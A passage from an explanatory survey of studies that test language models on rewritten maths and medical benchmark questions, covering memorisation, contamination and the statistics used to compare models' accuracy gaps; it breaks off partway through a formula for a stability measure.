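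Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and the numbers separately. With only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original questions. New numbers lowered scores further and made them vary more between tests, and changing both had the largest effect. When both changed, Gemma 2 9B's best score on the 50 tests was over 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15 points. The researchers found even the smaller variation with new names alarming, because they would not expect it from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

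### Longer questions and the argument about reasoning

One template is about a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. The version with one extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The version with two extra clauses also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

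Small models did far worse on the longer questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and to 41.8% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy falls faster with each added clause, although the questions get longer at a steady rate. They take this as a sign that models match a question to similar ones from their training data, which gets harder as questions become more complicated. Training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause slightly improved its accuracy on new questions of that length but lowered it on questions with two extra clauses.

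They conclude from these results, and from a further test with distractors on which every model did much worse, that current language models are probably incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps they saw in training. The results for the best models don't fit this conclusion very well. GPT-4o and o1-mini lost only 5 to 7 points with two extra clauses, and o1-preview lost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that o1-preview's performance was stable and rely on the distractor test to argue that it can't reason either. It is also hard to interpret how quickly the small models declined, because the extra clauses are not equally difficult. In the phone problem, one clause adds another price band, while the other introduces a percentage that applies only under a condition.

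### Random numbers in harder problems

GSM8K was already easy for the best models of 2024, which leaves little room for a gap. *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies the same method to harder problems. It tests more than 30 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on a benchmark called RV-Bench, which has 230 templates with five variants each. Half the templates come from the MATH test set and half from the mathematics section of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The researchers rewrote the LeetCode tasks as ordinary mathematics questions.

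One MATH problem is to find the cosine of angle ABM in a right triangle with legs AB = 10 and BC = 24, where M is the midpoint of the hypotenuse AC. Since M is equally far from all three corners, angle ABM equals angle BAC, and the cosine is AB/AC = 10/26, or about 0.38. A variant with AB = 16 and BC = 10 is solved the same way and has the answer 0.85, but its hypotenuse is √356 instead of a whole number. Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty of each template by hand and report that calculation errors were not significantly more common on the variants.

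The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on the originals and the variants, the gap between the two in percentage points, and the share of MATH templates for which the model solved all five variants.

| Model | MATH | LeetCode | All five MATH variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 97.4 → 92.5 (−4.9) | 82.6 → 77.6 (−5.0) | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0 → 92.5 (−7.5) | 80.0 → 72.2 (−7.8) | 85.2 |
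| o1-mini (reasoning) | 90.4 → 84.0 (−6.4) | 76.5 → 66.1 (−10.4) | 67.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 91.3 → 83.8 (−7.5) | 62.6 → 59.0 (−3.6) | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.6 → 85.0 (−4.5) | 66.1 → 58.3 (−7.8) | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.4 → 80.0 (−10.4) | 69.6 → 55.5 (−14.1) | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 → 76.7 (−6.8) | 61.7 → 50.1 (−11.6) | 57.4 |

Every model did worse on both sets when the questions had new numbers. Eighteen models solved more than 80% of the MATH originals. The six reasoning models among them lost an average of 6.7 points on MATH and 7.5 on LeetCode, while the other twelve lost 9.1 and 11.0. Reasoning models thus had a modest advantage, though it depends partly on which models one compares. QwQ-32B-Preview lost fewer points than Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same company. But DeepSeek-R1 lost more than DeepSeek-V3 on MATH and the same number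 on LeetCode. These two models also lost similar numbers of points in ThinkBench.

Hong and colleagues also counted the templates for which a model solved the original but failed at least four of the five variants, as one would expect if it had memorised the answer. This happened on 6.1% of MATH templates for each of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and on 16.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Since 6.1% is only seven templates, a few variants that are harder than intended could explain much of the stronger models' rate.

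The LeetCode results are difficult to explain by memorisation of the original questions. Hong and colleagues chose this source because models were unlikely to have seen programming tasks reworded as mathematics, yet the gaps were mostly at least as large as on MATH. Models may have remembered the sample inputs and answers that come with the programming tasks, but the researchers prefer the explanation that models become skilled at the kinds of problem they train on and transfer little of that skill to similar ones. Weaker models had larger gaps on MATH (a correlation of −0.72 between accuracy and the size of the drop), but this relationship was almost absent on LeetCode (−0.14).

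### One family puzzle in several versions

Templates can also show how a model's accuracy depends on the particular numbers in a question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used one very simple puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They tested models on four versions, usually with 60 attempts at each:

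| Version | Alice's siblings | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Changing the small numbers should barely affect the puzzle's difficulty, but the versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so the numbers may not be the only cause. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations by changing the final question. When they asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has or how many girls there are in total, the models did well on all versions. The models could parse the sentence, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but did not reliably combine these steps.

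In a later version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the puzzle had leaked into training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, solved all four versions almost perfectly. But its accuracy collapsed on some versions of a closely related puzzle about Alice and her brother Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy on most versions of that puzzle rose from near zero to near perfect, but it still failed the one about Alice and Bob. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, although a month is a short time for a new puzzle to enter a model's training data.

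To reduce this risk for reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used three less familiar puzzles with the same form of answer. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends, and the other two involve more people and relationships. The largest non-reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, averaged well under 20% accuracy across the three puzzles. Most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters averaged 30% to 60%, and o3-mini and o1-preview averaged over 70%. Most reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, still did far better on some versions than on others. Only o3-mini and o1-preview had similar accuracy across versions, and the researchers could not rule out that these two had trained on similar puzzles.

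This variation doesn't mean that reasoning made models less stable, because most non-reasoning models failed nearly every version and so had no room to vary. The puzzle about friends also produced some odd rankings. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 but only 0.3% of the attempts at this puzzle. The best of the eight models in that comparison was s1.1-32B, at 69.8%, although it had been the least robust reasoning model in ThinkBench. The researchers call the small variety of their puzzles a key limitation, and a different family of puzzles might well produce a different ranking.

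### Edits that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from ThinkBench, changes problems so that a remembered method can fail as well as a remembered answer. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels. The *simple edit* changes the answer but not the method, usually by changing the numbers. The *hard edit* changes as few words as possible but makes the old method fail. A second person checked every answer, and the team reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the reference answer.

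In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these are groups of neighbours, so the probability that the three sit next to one another is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit directly between the first and third. Each of the 10 groups of neighbours allows 2 such orders, so 10 × 2 = 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices qualify, and the answer is 1/36.

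Both kinds of variant stay very close to the originals. When the researchers searched the 279 originals for the one closest in meaning to an edited problem, they nearly always found the one it was based on, even after a hard edit. The next table gives seven models' accuracy (%), their number of wrong answers on the hard edits, and how many of those matched the original problem's answer.

| Model | Originals | Simple edit | Hard edit | Wrong on hard edit | Old answer |
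|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 61 | 10 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 60 | 9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 77 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 92 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 121 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 169 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 171 | 13 |

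Simple edits barely affected the three reasoning models, while the four non-reasoning models in the table lost between 0.4 and 6.1 points. On hard edits, the reasoning models lost 14 to 16 points and the same four non-reasoning models lost 21 to 28. The closest match between a reasoning and a non-reasoning model is Google's two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The thinking version lost 1.4 points on simple edits and 14.3 on hard ones, while the ordinary version lost 5.4 and 21.1.

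The hard edits make the problems harder by design, so the drop in scores on them does not measure memorisation. The edited problems often require more advanced mathematics, for instance when a larger number makes it impossible to try every case. The simple edits are a fairer comparison, and they exposed one clear case of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the problems from MATH's training set, which it had probably trained on, but only 7.3% after a simple edit. Its score did not fall on problems from the test set, where it solved 5.2% before the edit and 7.8% after.

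### Old answers and old methods as evidence of recall

When a model gives the original question's answer to a rewritten question, the error has fewer possible explanations than a lower score on variants. Nothing in the problem about five-page letters leads naturally to 624. AIME questions have a thousand possible answers, so a model that had merely miscalculated would seldom arrive at the old one by chance. A solution that follows the original method step by step, after an edit has made that method useless, is also unlikely to be a coincidence. Errors like these indicate what went wrong on a particular question, which an average over hundreds of questions cannot do.

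In MATH-Perturb, old answers made up 15% of o1-mini's errors on the hard edits, 16% of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's and 6% of o1-preview's, compared with about 8% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The shares were higher for o1-mini and Gemini because these models made fewer errors of other kinds. They gave the old answer 9 and 10 times, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o and 13 for Claude.

A model can give the original answer to a rewritten question without having recalled it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered 1/12 to the hard version of the round-table problem after reasoning that all three people must sit consecutively and losing track of the order. Someone who had never seen the original could make the same mistake by reading too quickly. Huang and colleagues gave Claude the problem 20 times. It was right half the time, and about three of its ten wrong answers came from this mistake.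 They also compared the full text of models' solutions to the original and edited problems, and found only one case where a model gave the same response to both. They concluded that models rarely recite a solution word for word and more often overlook or misunderstand the changed condition. A useful control would be a pair of newly written problems that differ in the same way, because a model that gave the first problem's answer to the second could not have remembered it from training.

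It is harder to count how often models reuse old methods, because somebody has to read the solutions. The team examined 20 errors by hand, all on hard edits of problems where the model had solved the original or the simple edit. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These included solutions that assumed the original conditions still applied or used the old technique without checking whether it was suitable. With so few examples, the difference could easily be due to chance. In total, o1-mini failed 56 hard edits after solving an easier version, while Claude failed 115. If the percentages held for all of these, memorisation would have caused about 22 errors for o1-mini, the reasoning model, and 29 for Claude.

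In one of o1-mini's errors, the model seems to have remembered what the original question asked for. The original is to find all integers n for which

$$\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the only solution is 5. The hard edit replaces 4 with 9 and the second 2 with 3, that is, n²/4 with n²/9 and n/2 with n/3, and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both work, then gave both as its answer. In 20 attempts, it made this mistake five times and no other.

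The researchers also tried putting the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the simple edits from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard edits, Claude solved 57 problems it had previously missed but failed 27 it had previously solved. o1-mini gained 24 problems and lost 24, so its score stayed the same. Some of the losses were probably random, since o1-mini could solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another, but the researchers found that the old solution misled models in some cases.

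### When a reasoning model reverts to the familiar problem

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a changed condition, but also more chances to dismiss it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models go back to a well-known problem even after understanding that the question is different, a tendency they call *reasoning rigidity*.

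Their test set has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. For the mathematics, GPT-4o-mini proposed five new conditions for each of 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and 130 difficult MATH problems. Then o4-mini and a human expert removed variants that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that had the same answer as the original, which left only 34 of the 450 AIME variants and 50 of the 650 MATH variants. The puzzles are famous ones changed to make them trivial. In the original Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the task is to work out how the population grows. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. A non-reasoning model answered correctly. In another puzzle,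 the statement that this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem was treated as a typo.

To separate misunderstanding from reversion, the researchers had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution reflected the conditions of the question. They then calculated accuracy both for all solutions and for only those that passed this test. The table compares QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the non-reasoning model it is based on.

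| Measure (%) | AIME: Qwen2.5 | AIME: QwQ | MATH: Qwen2.5 | MATH: QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the conditions | 75.6 | 81.8 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| Correct, all attempts | 45.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 34.8 |
| Correct, conditions understood | 59.1 | 49.2 | 56.0 | 47.6 |

The reasoning model, QwQ, interpreted the conditions correctly slightly more often, but was less likely to reach the right answer when it did. This would be expected if reasoning training had made reversion worse, but the evidence is weak. The margins of error on accuracy are about 6 to 8 points, and the ranges for the two models overlap in every comparison. QwQ could also have interpreted the question correctly and then failed for a reason unrelated to reversion.

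Jang and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the reasoning followed the old solution. They converted each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. If a response has p paragraphs, r₁ to r_p, their measure is

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big],$$

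which is the share of paragraphs that are more similar to the original solution than to the new one. They call it the *contamination ratio*, although it has nothing to do with benchmark items in training data. Accuracy was largely unaffected up to a ratio of about 40% and fell sharply beyond that. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on, while models without long reasoning had no consistent pattern. A paragraph can resemble the old solution simply because the two problems share most of their wording, but that would not explain why the resemblance increases.

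### Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers"

A simpler way to change a multiple-choice question is to remove the correct answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and left the rest unchanged. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. They tested six models in March and April 2025 and asked each to reason step by step.

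Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, a loss of 8.8 percentage points, and o3-mini went from 65 to 54, a loss of 16.2 points. Among the non-reasoning models, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, a loss of 38.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 18, 23 and 25 questions (26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 points), though not necessarily in that order, because the paper's text and table assign these figures to different models.

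This test separates reasoning from non-reasoning models more clearly than any other in this group. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions need the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should score equally well on each, and they attribute the lower scores to reliance on familiar answer patterns. But the new version is also harder. In the original, a model only has to pick the best option, while in the variant it must rule out every specific treatment or diagnosis listed. A model could work out the right answer, fail to find it in the list and choose the closest alternative. Because the old answer is no longer listed, the test cannot show whether the model would have repeated it. Replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers" in the same questions would help to show how much the unusual option itself affects each model.

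## Ways to calculate the gap

A model's gap compares its scores on the original and rewritten questions, and the result depends on the method of comparison. The method matters most when models start from very different scores, as reasoning and non-reasoning models usually do. On AIME-500, the older competition questions in ThinkBench, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.0% to 82.8% and GPT-4o from 27.8% to 19.7%. There are at least four reasonable ways to decide which model held up better.

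### Four scales

Let a be a model's accuracy on the original questions and a′ its accuracy on the variants.

- The gap in percentage points is a′ − a.
- The relative gap is (a′ − a)/a, the share of the original score that the model loses.
- The change in error rate is (1 − a′)/(1 − a), which tells how many times as many mistakes the model makes on the variants. (Subtracting the error rates instead would only give the gap in points with the sign reversed.)
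- The *odds ratio* compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. At 92% accuracy, a model gives 92 right answers for every 8 wrong ones, so its odds are 11.5. The ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)},$$

and a value of 1 means no change.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | −9.2 | −8.1 | GPT-4o |
| Relative gap | −10.0% | −29.1% | DeepSeek-R1 |
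| Error rate | 8.0% → 17.2% (× 2.15) | 72.2% → 80.3% (× 1.11) | GPT-4o |
| Odds | 11.5 → 4.8 (ratio 0.42) | 0.39 → 0.25 (ratio 0.64) | GPT-4o |

DeepSeek-R1 looks more robust only on the relative gap. Huang and colleagues used this measure to suggest that GPT-4o relies more on memorisation.

The same reversal appears across the whole AIME-500 comparison. The reasoning models had smaller relative gaps on average, but four of the five (all but o1-preview) had lower odds ratios than every non-reasoning model. Even when only the scenarios were new, where the reasoning models had looked strongest, their odds ratios (0.39 to 0.62) overlapped with those of the two large Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B (0.44 to 0.54).

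Each scale suits a different assumption about how rewriting affects scores. If a model had memorised a tenth of the answers it gets right, and failed those questions once they were reworded, its relative gap would be −10% whatever its starting score. If rewriting instead makes every question a little harder, the odds ratio is more natural, because a small increase in difficulty lowers a model's score only slightly when it finds the questions very easy or nearly impossible, and much more in between. The next table shows what happens to three models when rewriting halves each model's odds of answering correctly.

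| Originals | Variants | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | −4.7 | −47% |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 | −33% |
| 90% | 81.8% | −8.2 | −9% |

On the relative gap, the strongest of these models looks five times as robust as the weakest, although the rewriting affected their odds equally.

The odds ratio has its own bias, which works against strong models when some variants have wrong reference answers. Suppose that 8% of the variants had this fault and that rewriting had no other effect. A model with 92% accuracy would drop to 84.6%, an odds ratio of 0.48, while a model with 27.8% accuracy would drop to 25.6%, an odds ratio of 0.89. The weaker model's ratio is closer to 1 because it would have failed most of the faulty variants anyway. Nobody checked the AIME-500 variants by hand, so wrong reference answers could account for part of DeepSeek-R1's low ratio.

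When two models have the same original score, all four scales rank their gaps in the same order. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests AI agents by repeating each task with various disturbances, includes one such pair. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the undisturbed tasks of one benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much on the disturbed ones. *AgentPerturb* uses the relative gap for its other comparisons, including one between benchmarks. The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, but the models started from lower scores on Toolathlon, so whether they lost more there again depends on the scale.

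### Taking the worst of several scores

ThinkBench (Huang et al.) scores each question by averaging a model's result on the new scenario with its worst result across three kinds of noise. Read literally, this definition gives the model credit for the noise half only if it answers all three noisy versions correctly, which can lower its score by a large amount.

Suppose that a model answers every version of every question correctly with probability p, and that its attempts are independent. It scores p on the originals and p on the new scenarios, but it gets all three noisy versions right with probability p³. Its variant score is therefore (p + p³)/2, and its relative gap is

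$$\frac{(p+p^3)/2 - p}{p} = \frac{p^2-1}{2}.$$

At p = 0.5 the formula gives a gap of −37.5%, and at p = 0.9 it gives −9.5%. The weaker model seems to lose about four times as large a share of its score, even though both models are perfectly robust. For a model with DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy, the formula alone would produce a gap of −7.7%, close to DeepSeek-R1's actual gap of −10.0%.

Real models do not have the same chance of success on every question, and this makes the artificial gap smaller. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, its three attempts at a question all have the same result, and the formula produces no gap. If it solves half the questions 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, its average accuracy is still 50%, but the artificial gap is −13.5% instead of −37.5%.

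The calculation also assumes that the researchers took the minimum question by question, as their text says. An appendix describes it as the lowest accuracy across the three kinds of noise, which could mean that they scored each noisy set as a whole and took the lowest total. Some of the results fit this second reading better. Gemma 2 27B, for example, solved 6.2% of the AIME-500 originals and also had 6.2% as its worst noise score. On AIME 2024, o1-mini's worst noise score was 60.0%, above its 56.7% on the originals. If a model had to solve all three noisy versions of a question to get credit, both noise scores should usually have been lower. One score, s1.1-32B's 47.8% with noise on AIME 2024, fits neither reading because it is not a whole number of questions out of 30. It would be the average of three noisy sets if the model had solved 43 of the 90 questions.

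Taking the lowest of three totals distorts the gap much less. For a model unaffected by the rewriting, chance alone would lower the variant score by at most about 1 percentage point on 500 questions, or about 4 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) report both an average and a worst-case score, so their results show the size of the effect. They turned problems from three competitions into templates and generated up to five variants of each problem by changing the numbers. Their *loose* score is the average accuracy on the variants. Their *strict* score, which they recommend, counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all its variants. The table gives results for AMC23, a set of problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

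| Model | Originals (%) | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 (−3.5%) | 54.9 (−30.2%) |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 (−2.6%) | 57.0 (−22.9%) |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 (−7.2%) | 69.8 (−24.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4 | 27.4 (−18.2%) | 3.1 (−90.6%) |

The first three models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Yao and colleagues cite drops in the strict score such as these, which averaged 47.9% on AMC23, as evidence that some models trained this way rely on superficial patterns. But the strict score requires up to five successes, while the original score requires only one. The "reasoning gap" of Srivastava and colleagues has the same problem. On the loose score, Light-R1 and Skywork barely declined. It would be fairer to compare the strict score with the share of original problems that a model solves five times in a row.

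DAPO-Qwen-32B was developed from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, so comparing the two is also useful. On the loose score, Qwen2.5-32B lost 6.0 points and DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 6.6. The trained model looks much more robust on the relative gap but somewhat less robust on the odds ratio (0.50, against 0.75 for the base model). The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is similar.

### Ceilings, floors and guessing

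The measures become less reliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. DeepSeek-R1 solved all the original MATH problems in RV-Bench, the test with random numbers, so every mistake on a variant counted as a loss and no gains could offset it. At 100%, the odds are infinite and the error rate is zero, so two of the four measures can't be used. When two models both solve nearly all of a benchmark, it may also hide a real difference between them, because rewriting has little effect on questions that easy.

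A very weak model can have a huge relative gap, as Mixtral-8x7B did. The relative gap is undefined for a model that solves none of the original questions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0% on the AIME 2024 originals and 1.7% on the variants. Researchers who leave such models out of an average should choose the cut-off before they see the results.

Models can score above zero on multiple-choice questions by guessing. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, Llama 3.2 3B scored 15.3% on the originals and 16.1% on the variants. Huang and colleagues list this as a 4.9% improvement and attribute both scores to guessing. Guessing is only part of the explanation, since it should produce about 25% and would be very unlikely to produce a score as low as 15.3% on 198 questions. The model may also have favored plausible wrong options or failed to give usable answers. Four other models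 in ThinkBench scored below 25% on the GPQA originals, and their relative gaps, from −3.0% to −14.5%, are weak evidence about robustness.

For stronger models, there is a simple correction. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 49.5% on the original questions to 44.7% on the rewritten ones. After correcting for random guessing, the estimated share of questions it knew fell from 32.7% to 26.3%, so the relative gap doubles from about −10% to −20%. The correction widens the gap from −8.7% to −13.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from −8.8% to −15.4% for DeepSeek-V3, so there is now a small difference between two models whose gaps were nearly equal. The correction assumes that models guess at random among all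 the options, but a model that can rule out one or two will guess correctly more often. AIME needs no such correction because its questions have a thousand possible answers.

### Comparing a model with the drop expected at its level

Image recognition researchers faced the problem of unequal starting points earlier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new set only because it started higher. The paper therefore proposes comparing a model's accuracy on the new set with that of other models that had the same original accuracy.

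They call the answer *effective robustness*. It requires a function β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the old one. The effective robustness of a model f is then

$$\rho(f) = a'(f) - \beta\big(a(f)\big),$$

the difference between its actual and its predicted score. To find β, the researchers used 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet. When they plotted the accuracies on a *logit* scale, that is, as the logarithm of the odds, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the line as

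$$\ln\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)} = w\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + b,$$

where w is its slope and b its height. If w = 1, the line predicts the same odds ratio, e^b, for every model. Effective robustness is therefore close to a comparison of odds ratios, except that the data decide how the expected ratio changes with accuracy.

A model with a high value is not necessarily useful, because a change in training could raise the value while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the new set when developers modify a model, which is unrelated to the relative gap. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.9 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME-500 variants, a large practical gain regardless of its gap.

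Huang and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, but their published scores allow a rough estimate. A line fitted to the eleven non-reasoning models on AIME-500 has a slope of about 1.04 and an intercept of about −0.39. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% on the originals, for which the line predicts 89.5% on the variants, but it scored 82.8%. All five reasoning models fall below the line, o1-preview by 1 point, s1.1-32B by 11 and the other three by 6 or 7. By this measure they were less robust than expected, the opposite of what the relative gap suggests.

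This result is fragile because a good fit needs many comparison models with a wide range of accuracies. There are only eleven here, and none solved more than 53.6% of the originals. The line has to be extended well beyond them to reach the reasoning models, which scored between 74% and 92%. Faulty variants would also make the true relationship curve downwards at high accuracies, because no model can do well on a question with a wrong reference answer.

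The relationship may not be linear. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend for ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 model misclassified them. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on the set. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet corresponded to at least eight on ImageNet-A. A set of rewritten questions could show a similar bend if its makers kept only the variants that a particular model failed.

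A line can also be misleading when the models learned from different data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the same new test set for both. The YFCC models seemed more robust when scores on the new test were predicted from accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the predictions used a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group looked better when the original test came from the other group's data source, because its models scored lower on that test and the line therefore predicted lower scores on the new one. Shi and colleagues then predicted scores from both original test sets at once. On one set of small images, this reduced the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

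Language models differ in their training data, and usually nobody outside the company knows how. A model trained on old AIME questions will score higher on the original questions, so it can fall below the line that predicts rewritten scores from original ones. Low effective robustness is a possible sign of contamination, but the measure is a poor way to tell whether one kind of model reasons more reliably than another.

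### Several variants of each question

With several variants per question, researchers can also measure how often a model gives the same answer across them. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a consistency ratio, the share of versions of a question that receive the most common answer. If a model answers five versions of the letter problem with 624, 624, 624, 312 and 312, the ratio is 3/5. The ratio would be 1 if the model gave the wrong answer, 312, every time, so researchers need to report accuracy as well.

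Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, gave them to 13 models, and turned off random word choice so that differences would come from the wording. Besides average accuracy, they report a worst-case score, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every version, like the strict score in VAR-MATH. They also report a best-case score, which is the share it answers correctly in at least one version.

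Another way to calculate the gap is to compare a model's result on the original question with its majority result across all versions. On problems from MATH, GPT-4o scored 79.2% by both measures, so the gap was zero. But the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems. GPT-4o was right on the original but wrong by majority on about 5% of the problems, and the reverse was true on about another 5%.

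Six Qwen3 models in the study, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answered with and without long reasoning. Reasoning raised both their accuracy and their consistency on average, though many answers still changed with the wording. The two gains may not be separate. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six benchmarks in 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, noise and different settings, and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

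Some of this connection is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right must nearly always agree with itself. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often a model's answers would agree if each were right or wrong independently. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 95% to 97%. If the answers were independent, they would all agree on 33% to 54% of the reviews, but they actually all agreed on 81% to 94%. Evidently, there was a stable set of reviews the models could classify and a few they could not. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency. On one reading test, two open models from OpenAI were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller to 56%.

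A model's results can also vary when it chooses its words partly at random. *DynaMath* (2024), which tests ten versions of each mathematics question with images, therefore also repeats the same version several times. If the results differ as often between repeats as between versions, the rewriting is not the cause.

### Stability and collapse point

Most of these measures treat all variants as equal, although some differ from the original far more than others. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, takes the amount of change into account. The study, from August 2026, starts from the same 100 GSM8K items as GSM-Symbolic and modifies them in seven ways, each at up to five levels of severity, for a total of 4,473 tests. *Accuracy* has its usual meaning for questions with an answer. *Stability* is accuracy weighted by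 how much of the text has changed:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i}{\sum_i d_i},$$

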